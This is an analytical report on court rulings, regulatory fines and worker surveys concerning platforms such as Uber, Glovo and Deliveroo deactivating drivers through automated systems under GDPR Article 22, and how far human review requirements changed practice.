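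On 11 March 2021, between the default judgment and its publication, the same Amsterdam court decided a separate case about four other drivers. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) merges the two cases, but its description of three drivers from Britain and one from Lisbon fits this one. This time Uber defended itself. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, it argued that software flags possible fraud, a specialized team then investigates, and the team can deactivate an account only if two members agree. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 did not apply and Uber did not have to explain how the software worked. Uber did have to give two of the drivers the data behind its decisions.

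Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that the court believed Uber's description of its team because the drivers had not contested it. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Each side had therefore won the case in which the other failed to dispute its account, and neither ruling tested what Uber's staff had done with a driver's file. Uber's description still persuaded Gellert and colleagues, who welcomed a stronger right to an explanation but called the Uber case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

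A third ruling that month went partly against Ola, a rival ride-hailing app whose software automatically deducted money from drivers for trips it classed as invalid. The court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognized a GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision. The court was less receptive to complaints about how the two companies match drivers with passengers, because the drivers had not shown that matching affected them significantly.

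### What Uber could prove about its reviewers

The drivers appealed. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments, one on the four deactivated drivers and two on requests for data by six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers.

*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defense in the deactivation case. According to Uber, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. Two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to examine other facts besides the software's output. However, Uber's privacy notice from the same period gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

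By now the drivers were disputing that people had made the decisions, and the court looked for evidence of what the staff had done in these cases. Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, records that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków team had contacted after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent. According to AI Incident Database, Uber also had not made clear how well qualified the staff were. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in a Fountain Court Chambers note by Jacob Turner, a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. It therefore treated the three dismissals as solely automated and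 found that Uber had infringed Article 22.

The court held that a company relying on human review has to show that the review took place and could have affected the decision. It did not establish that the Kraków team approved every flag, or that its members spent only seconds on each. A platform holds all the records, so it is reasonable to expect it to produce some. But a company that reviewed carefully and kept poor records would lose just as one that never reviewed would.

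Uber could also object that the court gave too much weight to talking to the driver. Location traces and payment records may settle a fraud case without a phone call, and a warning can help a driver who is cheating hide the evidence. For Nadia, however, the call would have been the only useful part of the review. Two careful employees looking at her score and her three cancellations would have had the same information as the software, because neither screen showed the roadworks. In a case like hers, the driver knows some relevant facts that the records don't include.

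The fourth driver lost because Uber had, by its undisputed account, interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation. The court found that this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible, and it did not need to decide whether the interviewer had an open mind. A platform reading the judgment could conclude that it should interview drivers before dismissing them, which would be a real improvement if the interviewers were free to reject the software's flag. It could also conclude that a short scripted interview would be enough.

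### What the drivers obtained

Uber had to tell the three successful drivers which factors went into the decision and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court replied that secrecy could justify withholding some details but not refusing all disclosure. Neither BDK Advokati nor the union's publicity mentions an order to reopen an account or to compensate anyone for lost earnings.

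The other two judgments extended the duty to explain beyond dismissal. In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted requests about matching, fares and fraud probability scores. WageIndicator adds that Uber had supplied some drivers' data as PDF files, which the court did not accept as machine-readable.

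Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020 and granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a platform that has a real person decide whether to dismiss a flagged driver satisfies Article 22 and no longer owes the driver an explanation of the algorithm under this provision. That gives platforms a reason to involve people, but it leaves the driver with little information if the person simply trusted a bad score. The Platform Work Directive's broader duty to explain closes this gap where member states have put it into law.

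Uber did not fully comply. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it still owed an explanation to two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them more detail about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the decision. Uber also repeated its argument that the dismissals had not been automated, which the higher court had already rejected. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. She ordered it to pay the two drivers €584,000 in accumulated penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, with no cap.

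At €4,000 a day, the €584,000 penalty represents 146 days of withholding the information. A full year would cost Uber about €1.46 million, payable to two drivers. A company of its size could easily pay that to keep its fraud rules secret. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court judged Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient, so the company was evidently able to explain at least one dismissal.

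Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work, lists no development after the October order. It is unclear whether Uber overturned the penalties on appeal, paid them, or told the two drivers how the software had assessed them.

| Ruling | Drivers | Finding on human involvement | What the court ordered |
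|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, 24 February 2021 | Six Uber drivers | None; Uber absent | Reinstatement and just under €99,000 in total |
| District Court, 11 March 2021 | Four other Uber drivers | Meaningful; drivers did not contest it | Data for two drivers, no explanation of the software |
| Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 | Three of those four | Not shown to be more than symbolic | Information about the factors and their weights |
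| Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 | The fourth | Plausible, because of an interview | Nothing |
| District Court, 5 October 2023 | Two of the three successful drivers | Settled by the appeal ruling | €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day |

### Challenges outside the Amsterdam judgments

Some disputes end before a court decides whether the software was at fault. In Britain, Uber Eats required a courier, Mr Manjang, to take selfies so that facial recognition software could confirm his identity, and he could not work if he failed the check. He brought a discrimination claim, and the company compensated him, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated against* (2024). Because the claim was settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software had discriminated. Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making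 in court*, summarizing a Guardian report, describes a dispute that ended similarly, with Uber apologizing to a driver named Iftimie and admitting a mistake. Such settlements may be the best result for the worker, who gets money or an apology without waiting years, but they set no precedent for the next worker.

In May 2025 the Dutch National Contact Point, a government body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, published its findings on Uber. According to the OECD's summary, it found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short of the guidelines on transparency, non-discrimination and effective ways to complain. The finding is broader than the Amsterdam judgments, which covered a handful of people. It came two years after the appeal ruling, but the complaint dates from 2022 or earlier, so it does not show that Uber ignored the ruling. The contact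 point is not a court and cannot order a company to reinstate a driver or change its software.

A larger case is now before the Dutch courts. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating trips by solely automated decisions. The foundation is suing on behalf of everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026) puts the group at over 240,000 drivers. In a preliminary report commissioned by the foundation, the consultancy Oxera estimates that 48 percent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one party's claims, and they concern pay, not dismissal.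 The case is relevant here because the foundation wants the court to make Uber stop the automated decisions altogether, whereas the deactivated drivers asked for their own accounts and data.

### How far the rulings answer the four questions

Judgments are good evidence of how courts read the word "solely". They also reveal facts that a platform would otherwise keep private, such as the dozens of rules in Uber's fraud software and the rule that two employees must agree. But they are poor evidence of how often software dismisses people without a real review. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Uber had 70,000 drivers in Britain at the time, and the two Amsterdam deactivation cases included a total of eight British drivers. Most drivers who lose an account lack the money and time to sue a company in another country, and these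 eight had a union's support.

The cases that reach judgment are not a random sample. Unions pick clients with sympathetic facts, which may make dismissal by software look worse than it is. Platforms can settle the claims they expect to lose, which makes it look better. The judgments alone don't show which effect is larger. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023), a book chapter on the 2021 rulings, argues that they reveal practical barriers to using data rights at all, but that courts are well placed to remove some of them.

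The rulings provide almost no evidence for the normal-technology view that institutions delay high-stakes AI. Uber's fraud software was already running when the four drivers began their case in October 2020, more than two years after the GDPR began to apply. No ruling establishes when or why Uber set up its review team in Kraków. Uber may have done so because of Article 22, and without the law there might have been no people in the process at all. But a company also has commercial reasons to check its fraud flags, since it has to replace every driver it wrongly dismisses.

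The rulings also do not show that the law ended a practice. No court in these cases ordered Uber to switch off its fraud software or change how it dismissed other drivers. Six months after the appeal judgment, Uber was still telling a judge that the dismissals had not been automated. It may have improved its procedure for later drivers while defending its earlier dismissals, but evidence of this would have to come from inside the company or from a regulator.

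Courts changed some individual decisions, at least formally. All six reinstatement orders came from the case in which Uber did not appear. In the deactivation case that both sides argued on appeal, the drivers established that software had dismissed them unlawfully and won the right to learn the reasons for their dismissals. This took about two and a half years from the start of the lawsuit, and Nadia would have needed another job in the meantime.

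The October 2023 order is the only direct evidence in the rulings of whether the effect lasted, and it is discouraging. Uber had lost in a higher court and faced a daily penalty, yet it still withheld the explanation for months. The court's threat of uncapped payments may have worked in the end, but it would have secured an explanation for only two people and would not have stopped the software from suspending other drivers.

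## Regulators' investigations and fines

A data protection authority can examine how a company treats all its drivers and fine it for the whole practice, whereas the Amsterdam judges could rule only on the drivers who had sued. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a €824.99 million fine against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers without human involvement. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranks it second among all GDPR fines, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The Meta fine was for data transfers, so Uber's is the largest so far for automated decisions. The Dutch authority also reports that Uber has stopped the practice, which makes this case the best evidence yet that a human review law may have ended one.

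### What the Dutch authority found

The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior on the road and their customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the investigation, three automated practices broke the law: suspending drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, suspending them temporarily for low ratings, and closing their accounts permanently for low ratings. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority therefore did not have to decide, as the Amsterdam courts had, whether the staff who looked at a file had done anything useful.

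Sterling reports that the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if they appeared to have made needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. Nadia's three cancellations would look much like the latter. By the authority's reasoning, her suspension was unlawful as soon as it took effect, and a prompt and careful answer from support would not have made it lawful. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as saying that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", which describes a prior human decision rather than a later review.

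The three practices do not include permanently closing accounts for suspected fraud. Uber says it never did this without human review, and the authority's public findings do not contradict this. So software acted alone in the milder fraud cases and in all the ratings cases, but people reviewed suspected fraud before Uber permanently closed an account. One possible reason is that a fraud file can contain an innocent explanation, while an average rating seems to give a reviewer nothing to investigate. But passengers also give drivers low ratings because of traffic, fares or prejudice, and a person reading the comments might notice.

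Uber broke another rule by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the authority has not published how the fine is split between this violation and the decisions themselves, or how many drivers the software deactivated.

### Uber's defense and the figure of 126 drivers

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Their length matters under Article 22's test of significant effect, since a driver who loses two hours of work has a much weaker claim than one who loses a week. The authority evidently thought the suspensions met that test, but a court might want to see how long they lasted.

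Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. However, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it *no longer* closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This would imply that it once did, though the wording may just be a loose paraphrase. Uber's logs from the period should settle the matter on appeal.

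In its defense, Uber says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low customer ratings. That figure cannot be used to calculate the fine per affected driver, which would come to about €6.5 million, because it covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022. It also excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, and there may have been far more of those. The complaint behind the case came from 171 drivers in France alone, although it also dealt with other matters, so some of them may never have lost an account.

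The figure also leaves out the failure to inform drivers, which affected people whom Uber never deactivated. About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of some earlier breaches, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, a copy on gamestartup.netlify.app of the authority's statement on a previous fine. Dividing by 120,000 gives a little under €6,900 per driver, but this is no better as a measure of harm, since most of those drivers kept working without interruption.

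The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, and none of the money goes to the drivers, who would have to sue for their lost income. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to recover that income. Still, Uber's complaint that the fine is disproportionate has some merit. If the software suspended a few thousand people for an afternoon each, €825 million would be a large fine. Publishing the number of drivers affected and the hours they lost would be the best way to answer the complaint.

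### From complaint to fine

The drivers took their case to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organization, which complained to CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. (PersonalData.IO's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019 and credits a driver, Brahim Ben Ali, with leading it.) Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority had to take the lead. It opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

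The fine came five years and four months later, about six years after the complaint and eight after the conduct began. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary dated 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Part of the delay arose because the complaint raised several issues and the Dutch authority dealt with them one at a time, leaving until last the one that had cost drivers their income. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million over transparency, objecting among other things to guidance that Uber gave drivers only in English (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). In July 2024 it fined Uber another €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection.

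Of the Dutch fines on Uber, only the 2026 fine was about how much human judgment is required when an algorithm's decisions affect a person's income. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) treats all the fines as one long disagreement over that question, but the authority's first fine on Uber, €600,000 in 2018, was for reporting a data breach late.

The dates weaken the normal-technology view's claim about delay. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the authority found fully automated deactivation at Uber from that year until 2022. One of the world's largest platforms thus used a prohibited system for high-stakes decisions during roughly the first four years of the prohibition. Uber might have automated even more without the law, since it kept people involved in permanent closures for fraud. But it also had commercial reasons to keep them, and nobody has produced a document showing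 that lawyers held the engineers back.

### Why Uber stopped

According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, "Uber has now stopped the violations". This comes from the party that prosecuted the case, so it carries more weight than a company's assurance would. The change applies to the whole practice, which no Amsterdam judgment did. If the law caused Uber to stop, that is real evidence that institutions can restrain automation after the fact.

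The summary does not give a date or a reason for the change. The conduct under investigation ended in 2022, which may be when Uber changed its system or may only be where the investigators' evidence stopped. In a statement to the Associated Press, carried by ABC News in *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Both accounts put the end of the practice well before August 2026, so the fine cannot have caused Uber to end it.

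The investigation could have led Uber to put a person into the process. It had been open since April 2021, and Uber was also defending the Amsterdam lawsuits from late 2020. With a regulator requesting its records and drivers suing over the same practice, Uber had good reason to add human review, and a change in 2022 would fit that explanation. But Uber may also have found that its ratings rule removed drivers it needed when demand returned after the pandemic, or it may have replaced the software for reasons unrelated to Europe. One could test these explanations by checking whether Uber made the same change at the same time in countries with no such law. If it did, the European investigation explains less of the change.

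The €290 million fine is a reason for caution about crediting enforcement with changes at Uber, because the cause of the change is better documented in that case. According to the summons by WIE International, the foundation suing Uber over pay, the unlawful transfers ran from August 2021 to 27 November 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that they ended when Uber adopted the successor to Privacy Shield, the transfer agreement between the EU and the United States that the Court of Justice had struck down in 2020. The new framework, negotiated by governments, made the transfers lawful with little change in what Uber did. The fine followed eight months later. The smaller transparency case looks more like a response to the regulator, since the authority acknowledged that Uber had already corrected some of the problems, according to PYMNTS. In all the cases that arose from the French complaint, Uber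 had changed something before the authority fined it, so if Dutch enforcement altered Uber's behavior, it did so through the investigations.

It is also hard to tell what replaced the old system. Uber says that its process includes human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal. A person may now decide before any suspension with serious effects, as Verdier said the law requires. Software may still suspend drivers at once, but for periods too short to count as significant before a person takes over. Or Uber may have stopped deactivating drivers for low ratings in Europe. In any of these cases an authority could report that the violations have stopped, but the effects on Nadia would be very different. If a person decides first, she keeps driving until somebody has looked at her file, but if software still suspends her at once, she loses her Thursday evening, though perhaps not the eight days.

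Uber's change affected only deactivation, so it would be no defense to WIE International's pending lawsuit, which concerns pay and the distribution of trips.

### The Italian orders against Glovo and Deliveroo

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against food delivery platforms much sooner and imposed much smaller fines. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" that drew on customer and restaurant feedback and on work at busy hours, and riders with high scores booked shifts first. A rider with a low score could have an open account but hardly any work. The Garante found that riders had no adequate way to reach a person, give their side or contest the result. It gave the company 60 days to start fixing this and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

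A month later it fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million on similar grounds, over the software that assigned orders and had ranked riders for shifts. Here too the company had made changes before the fine, dropping the ranking system in November 2020.

Both decisions were mainly about access to work, and both relied on the part of Article 22 that requires safeguards for automated decisions. A platform could keep its software and satisfy the Garante by giving riders a working route to human review. The Dutch authority went further and asked for a person to be involved at the start. A platform operating in both countries might reasonably wonder which reading of the article to design for.

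Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled it as excessive. In September 2023 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, overturned that ruling and sent the case back to Milan. By then the Garante was looking at the company again. In October 2022 a rider named Sebastian Galassi had died in a road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo. After his death the company sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms.

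In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that riders subject to automated decisions lacked the safeguards Article 22 requires, including human intervention. It ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account, and banned it from further processing the biometric data it used to check riders' faces.

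The second decision is the closest thing in the regulators' files to a test of whether an order has a lasting effect, and Foodinho did badly on it. In 2021 the Garante ordered the company to give riders access to a person, and three years later it penalized the company for much the same failure. In fairness to Foodinho, its first fine was under challenge for most of that time and its software had changed. But the duty to provide human intervention still applied, and a platform that had taken the order seriously would have built the missing review into its next system.

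In 2026 Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian businesses came under court supervision in Milan over suspected labor exploitation. Such supervision can affect how a company is run much more than a privacy fine can. But the suspicion concerns riders' treatment and pay, and would be the same if a human manager had approved every blocked account. Any improvement that follows should therefore be credited to labor and criminal law, not to human review.

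| Date | Company | Sanction | Subject | Evidence on human review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Uber | €600,000 | Late report of a data breach | No |
| June 2021 | Foodinho (Glovo) | €2.6 million and an order to change | Scores and work allocation without adequate human intervention | Yes |
| July 2021 | Deliveroo Italy | €2.5 million and an order to change | Shift ranking and order assignment | Yes |
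| December 2023 | Uber | €10 million | Information for drivers and access to data | No |
| July 2024 | Uber | €290 million | Data transfers to the United States | No |
| November 2024 | Foodinho (Glovo) | €5 million and an order to change | Automated decisions, account blocks, location and biometric data | Yes |
| 2026 | Glovo and Deliveroo in Italy | Court supervision | Suspected labor exploitation | No |
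| August 2026 | Uber | €824.99 million | Automatic deactivation; information for drivers | Yes |

### Whether fines of this size deter

Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the fine is about 1.85 percent of a year's turnover, or just under a week's worth. It is 46 percent of the maximum the authority could have imposed, according to PPC Land. Turnover overstates a company's ability to pay, because most of it goes to drivers and other costs. Uber's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). At that rate, the fine would take about two months' operating profit, which shareholders would notice but the business would survive.

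It is better to compare the fine with the cost of obeying the law. If a trained reviewer needs 15 minutes per flag and costs €30 an hour, each review costs €7.50. At that price, €825 million would have bought Uber 110 million reviews, or more than 900 for each of its roughly 120,000 European drivers. Even if Uber had expected only a 1 percent chance of such a fine, the expected penalty would have paid for nine reviews per driver, so a company that took the threat seriously would have hired the reviewers.

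The possible fine is large enough to deter, so if the threat is weak, the reason must be the odds and timing of a fine, and both were poor. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases from 2018 to 2023. If Uber had taken that as its risk, the expected fine would have been about €250,000, enough to pay for one review for every four drivers. The average case is a poor guide to Uber's, since few complaints have the backing of 171 organized drivers and a human rights group. But such organization is rare, and a platform choosing its software in 2018 had no precedent to fear. PPC Land also reports that almost 40 percent of people the authority surveyed in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in on an automated decision, and people seldom complain about losing a right they don't know they have.

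A large fine is still a substantial cost even when payment is delayed for years. A company that discounts future costs at 8 percent a year would treat €825 million due in eight years as about €445 million today. Delay does more harm by leaving time for the fine to be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. Uber is contesting three of its four Dutch fines, and those three account for all but €600,000 of the €1.13 billion total.

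Uber's filings suggest that it did not expect a fine to change how it operates. In *Note 14* to its 2025 accounts, filed in February 2026, the company told investors that it did not expect its outstanding legal and regulatory matters to have a material adverse effect on its business. It had set aside $2.1 billion for all such matters worldwide, including some taxes. The note does not mention the Dutch investigation by name, and companies write these passages cautiously, so the statement is only weak evidence of what Uber expected.

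Industry groups object that late fines punish companies for guessing wrong about unclear law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, made this argument against the €290 million fine, saying that regulators had offered no helpful guidance while the rules on data transfers to the United States were in doubt. The argument has some force for data transfers but much less for deactivation, because European authorities had published guidelines on automated decisions in 2018, and a system with no human involvement was never a borderline case under the rule.

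The fine may matter more to companies that have not yet paid one. Before August 2026, a platform's lawyers could say Article 22 had led only to small fines in Italy and awkward judgments in Amsterdam. Now they have to mention a fine of close to a billion dollars. Any change in how other platforms suspend workers would show up in 2027 at the earliest. The appeal could still reduce the fine, and the proposed rewrite of Article 22 could make much of the punished conduct lawful.

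## Appeal records and surveys of deactivated workers

The best available evidence on how often platforms deactivate workers, and how often a review corrects a mistake, comes from surveys and from organizations that handle appeals. Most of it is American, and worker groups collected much of it. The Dutch authority fined Uber without publishing how many drivers Uber's software had deactivated, and the Amsterdam courts ruled on only a handful of cases. The platforms could answer most of the open questions from their own databases but have released few figures.

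### How many workers lose their accounts

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 people in Texas who had worked for a ride-hailing or delivery app for at least a month. Platforms had deactivated 40 of them, just under a third, at least once. Human Rights Watch recruited respondents through Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, which hired one app worker each in Austin, Dallas and Houston to share flyers and post on social media. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 476 people answered at least one question. Human Rights Watch removed ineligible and fraudulent entries and outliers, and gave each remaining respondent a $15 gift card. It warned that the results do not represent all Texas app workers.

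The share was twice as high in California, where 66 percent of drivers in one survey had lost access to Uber, Lyft or both at some point. For its report *Fired by An App* (2023), the drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United worked with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, to survey 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers between April and July 2022. The two groups recruited through the association's members, Facebook ads and community organizations, and they acknowledge that drivers who wanted to document a deactivation may have been more likely to respond.

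Uber gives a much lower number, saying that fewer than 2 percent of its New York City drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025 (Khafagy, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, 2025). The two figures are closer than they look because the California survey counted every suspension over a driver's whole time on the apps, including one that lasted 36 hours, whereas Uber counted only permanent closures over six months. The California drivers who had lost an Uber account had worked for the company for four and a half years on average. At a steady 2 percent every six months, about one driver in six would permanently lose an account in that time. In the California survey, Uber had permanently closed the accounts of at most about one respondent in four, and self-selection could explain the remaining gap.

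None of these figures counts decisions made by software alone, because workers seldom know who or what decided. Thirty percent of the deactivated drivers in California, and a third of those in Texas, said they had received no explanation. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and found that they believed people were making decisions that software made. (Krishnan Narayanan of IIT Madras, not Arvind Narayanan.) Uber claimed in *Driver access to the platform* (2023), slides on the website of Minnesota's labor department, that a human reviews every safety report before the company bans a driver. If so, some drivers who blame an algorithm were banned by a person.

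### Appeals inside the company

In California, 10 percent of deactivated drivers on each app had won an appeal. The success rate of appeals was higher, because many drivers never made one. Forty percent of those deactivated by Uber said the company had not told them enough about how to appeal. Nine percent appealed and got no answer, and 9 percent got an answer but felt that Uber had not seriously considered their case. If these two 9 percent groups and the 10 percent who won do not overlap and include everyone who appealed, 28 percent of deactivated Uber drivers appealed and a little over a third of those won.

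Nearly half of the 40 deactivated workers in Texas said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. That is plausible, but the group is fewer than 20 people, and the organization could not confirm their stories with the platforms. More than a third of the 40 could not work out how to appeal, so some of the workers who were never cleared may also have been deactivated by mistake.

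Appeal figures miss mistakes that workers never contest, such as one made about Sandra C., a Shipt worker in Austin whom Human Rights Watch interviewed. Shipt told her that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, but she took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and reinstated her six days later, after she had taken it twice more.

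The figures from New York appear to contradict each other. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, collected surveys from 341 deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analyzed them. More than two-thirds of the drivers said they had received no notice before losing access, as Wishnia reports in *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95 percent were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival group that Uber partly funds, helped develop Uber's appeals panel. The Guild replied that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in the previous year, or 90 percent of the cases it opened.

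Both sets of figures could be accurate. If 4,000 reinstatements are 90 percent of the Guild's cases, about 440 drivers lost in one year, which is more than the 146 unsuccessful appellants in the survey, some of whom had appealed directly to Uber. Drivers who have returned to work also have less reason to fill in an alliance survey about deactivation. The Guild's rate is biased in the other direction, since drivers accused of assault or theft cannot use the panel. *Driven Out By AI*, a much larger survey by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, covers 727 drivers across the United States and describes the appeals process as broken. It too includes only people who had lost an account, so it cannot show how common deactivation is.

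A rejected appeal does not prove that the platform was right. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes an immigrant couple in Seattle who bought a $50,000 car to drive in shifts. The platform deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents" after a mechanic wrote the wrong model year on the car's inspection form. The couple sent a corrected form and appealed, but the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and that its decision was final. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that support staff told a Chicago Uber driver named Knowles that an AI system had flagged her license. Uber denied her appeal, but within days of a reporter's inquiry it restored her account and paid her for three lost months. Someone at Uber evidently had the power to correct the decision, but her appeal had either not reached that person or not persuaded them.

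Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company does not provide the appeals process California law requires (Wallace, 2026, *USA*). Some drivers in the association's own survey had won appeals four years earlier. This complicates the claim but does not refute it, because a company can grant occasional appeals without having a process drivers can find and use.

### Seattle and Washington State

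The fullest appeal records come from Seattle, where Uber and Lyft drivers gained a right to challenge deactivations in July 2021, with help from a center run by Drivers Union. In its first six months, the center identified 560 deactivations that it considered unwarranted, represented 479 drivers and got 140 of their accounts reactivated (29 percent). The count stopped at the end of 2021, before slower cases could finish. A statewide system replaced the city's in January 2023. Seattle's newer ordinance, which covers delivery and other app workers, is separate.

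University of Washington researchers later examined 1,420 of the center's cases from July 2021 to January 2023. Yoon-Hendricks reports in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (2023) that about 80 percent of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back. The university and the think tank New America paid for the research, and the union helped the researchers reach drivers for interviews.

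The 80 percent applies to drivers who found the center and received its help. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for the broader claim that platforms overturn 80 percent of deactivation decisions on appeal, which would include drivers who appealed alone. Lyft objected that the original study's researchers had ignored its other review channels. The objection fairly limits the figure, but it does not clearly help Lyft. If Lyft's own staff had already corrected the obvious mistakes, the union should have received mostly difficult cases. Instead, over half involved what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired license, a scanned copy in place of an original document or a false result in an automated background check.

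The minor cases also show that a reactivation does not always correct an error. A platform may be right both to suspend a driver whose license has expired and to restore the account once the license is renewed. A false background check is a real mistake, but the outside company that ran the check may have made it. The researchers found that drivers of color were deactivated about as often as white drivers but got their accounts back more often, and they inferred that platforms more often removed drivers of color over problems that could be resolved.

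The Seattle records contain almost nothing about fraud software like the system that suspended Nadia. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27.4 percent of the union's cases in 2021, and document problems for 18.2 percent. Fraud allegations made up 0.6 percent, or about three drivers. Applying the 80 percent figure to the automatic fraud suspensions that the Dutch authority punished would therefore be a mistake.

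A union press release, The Stand's *UW study* (2023), reports that 80 percent of the 134 drivers surveyed could reach a helpful person at the center, but only 23 percent of those drivers strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber or Lyft. The comparison exaggerates the difference if many other drivers agreed, but less strongly. Still, it fits the accounts of drivers who made no progress until someone outside the company intervened.

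Later totals are less detailed. Union staff told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues in November 2024 that they had helped reactivate more than 1,400 drivers. The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025) put the number at nearly 2,000 by October 2025. The article lists this figure among the past year's victories, but it is probably a running total, which would mean up to 600 reactivations in about a year. Under the state system, drivers can appeal only if the platform has blocked them for at least three consecutive days, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Nadia's eight days would meet that threshold.

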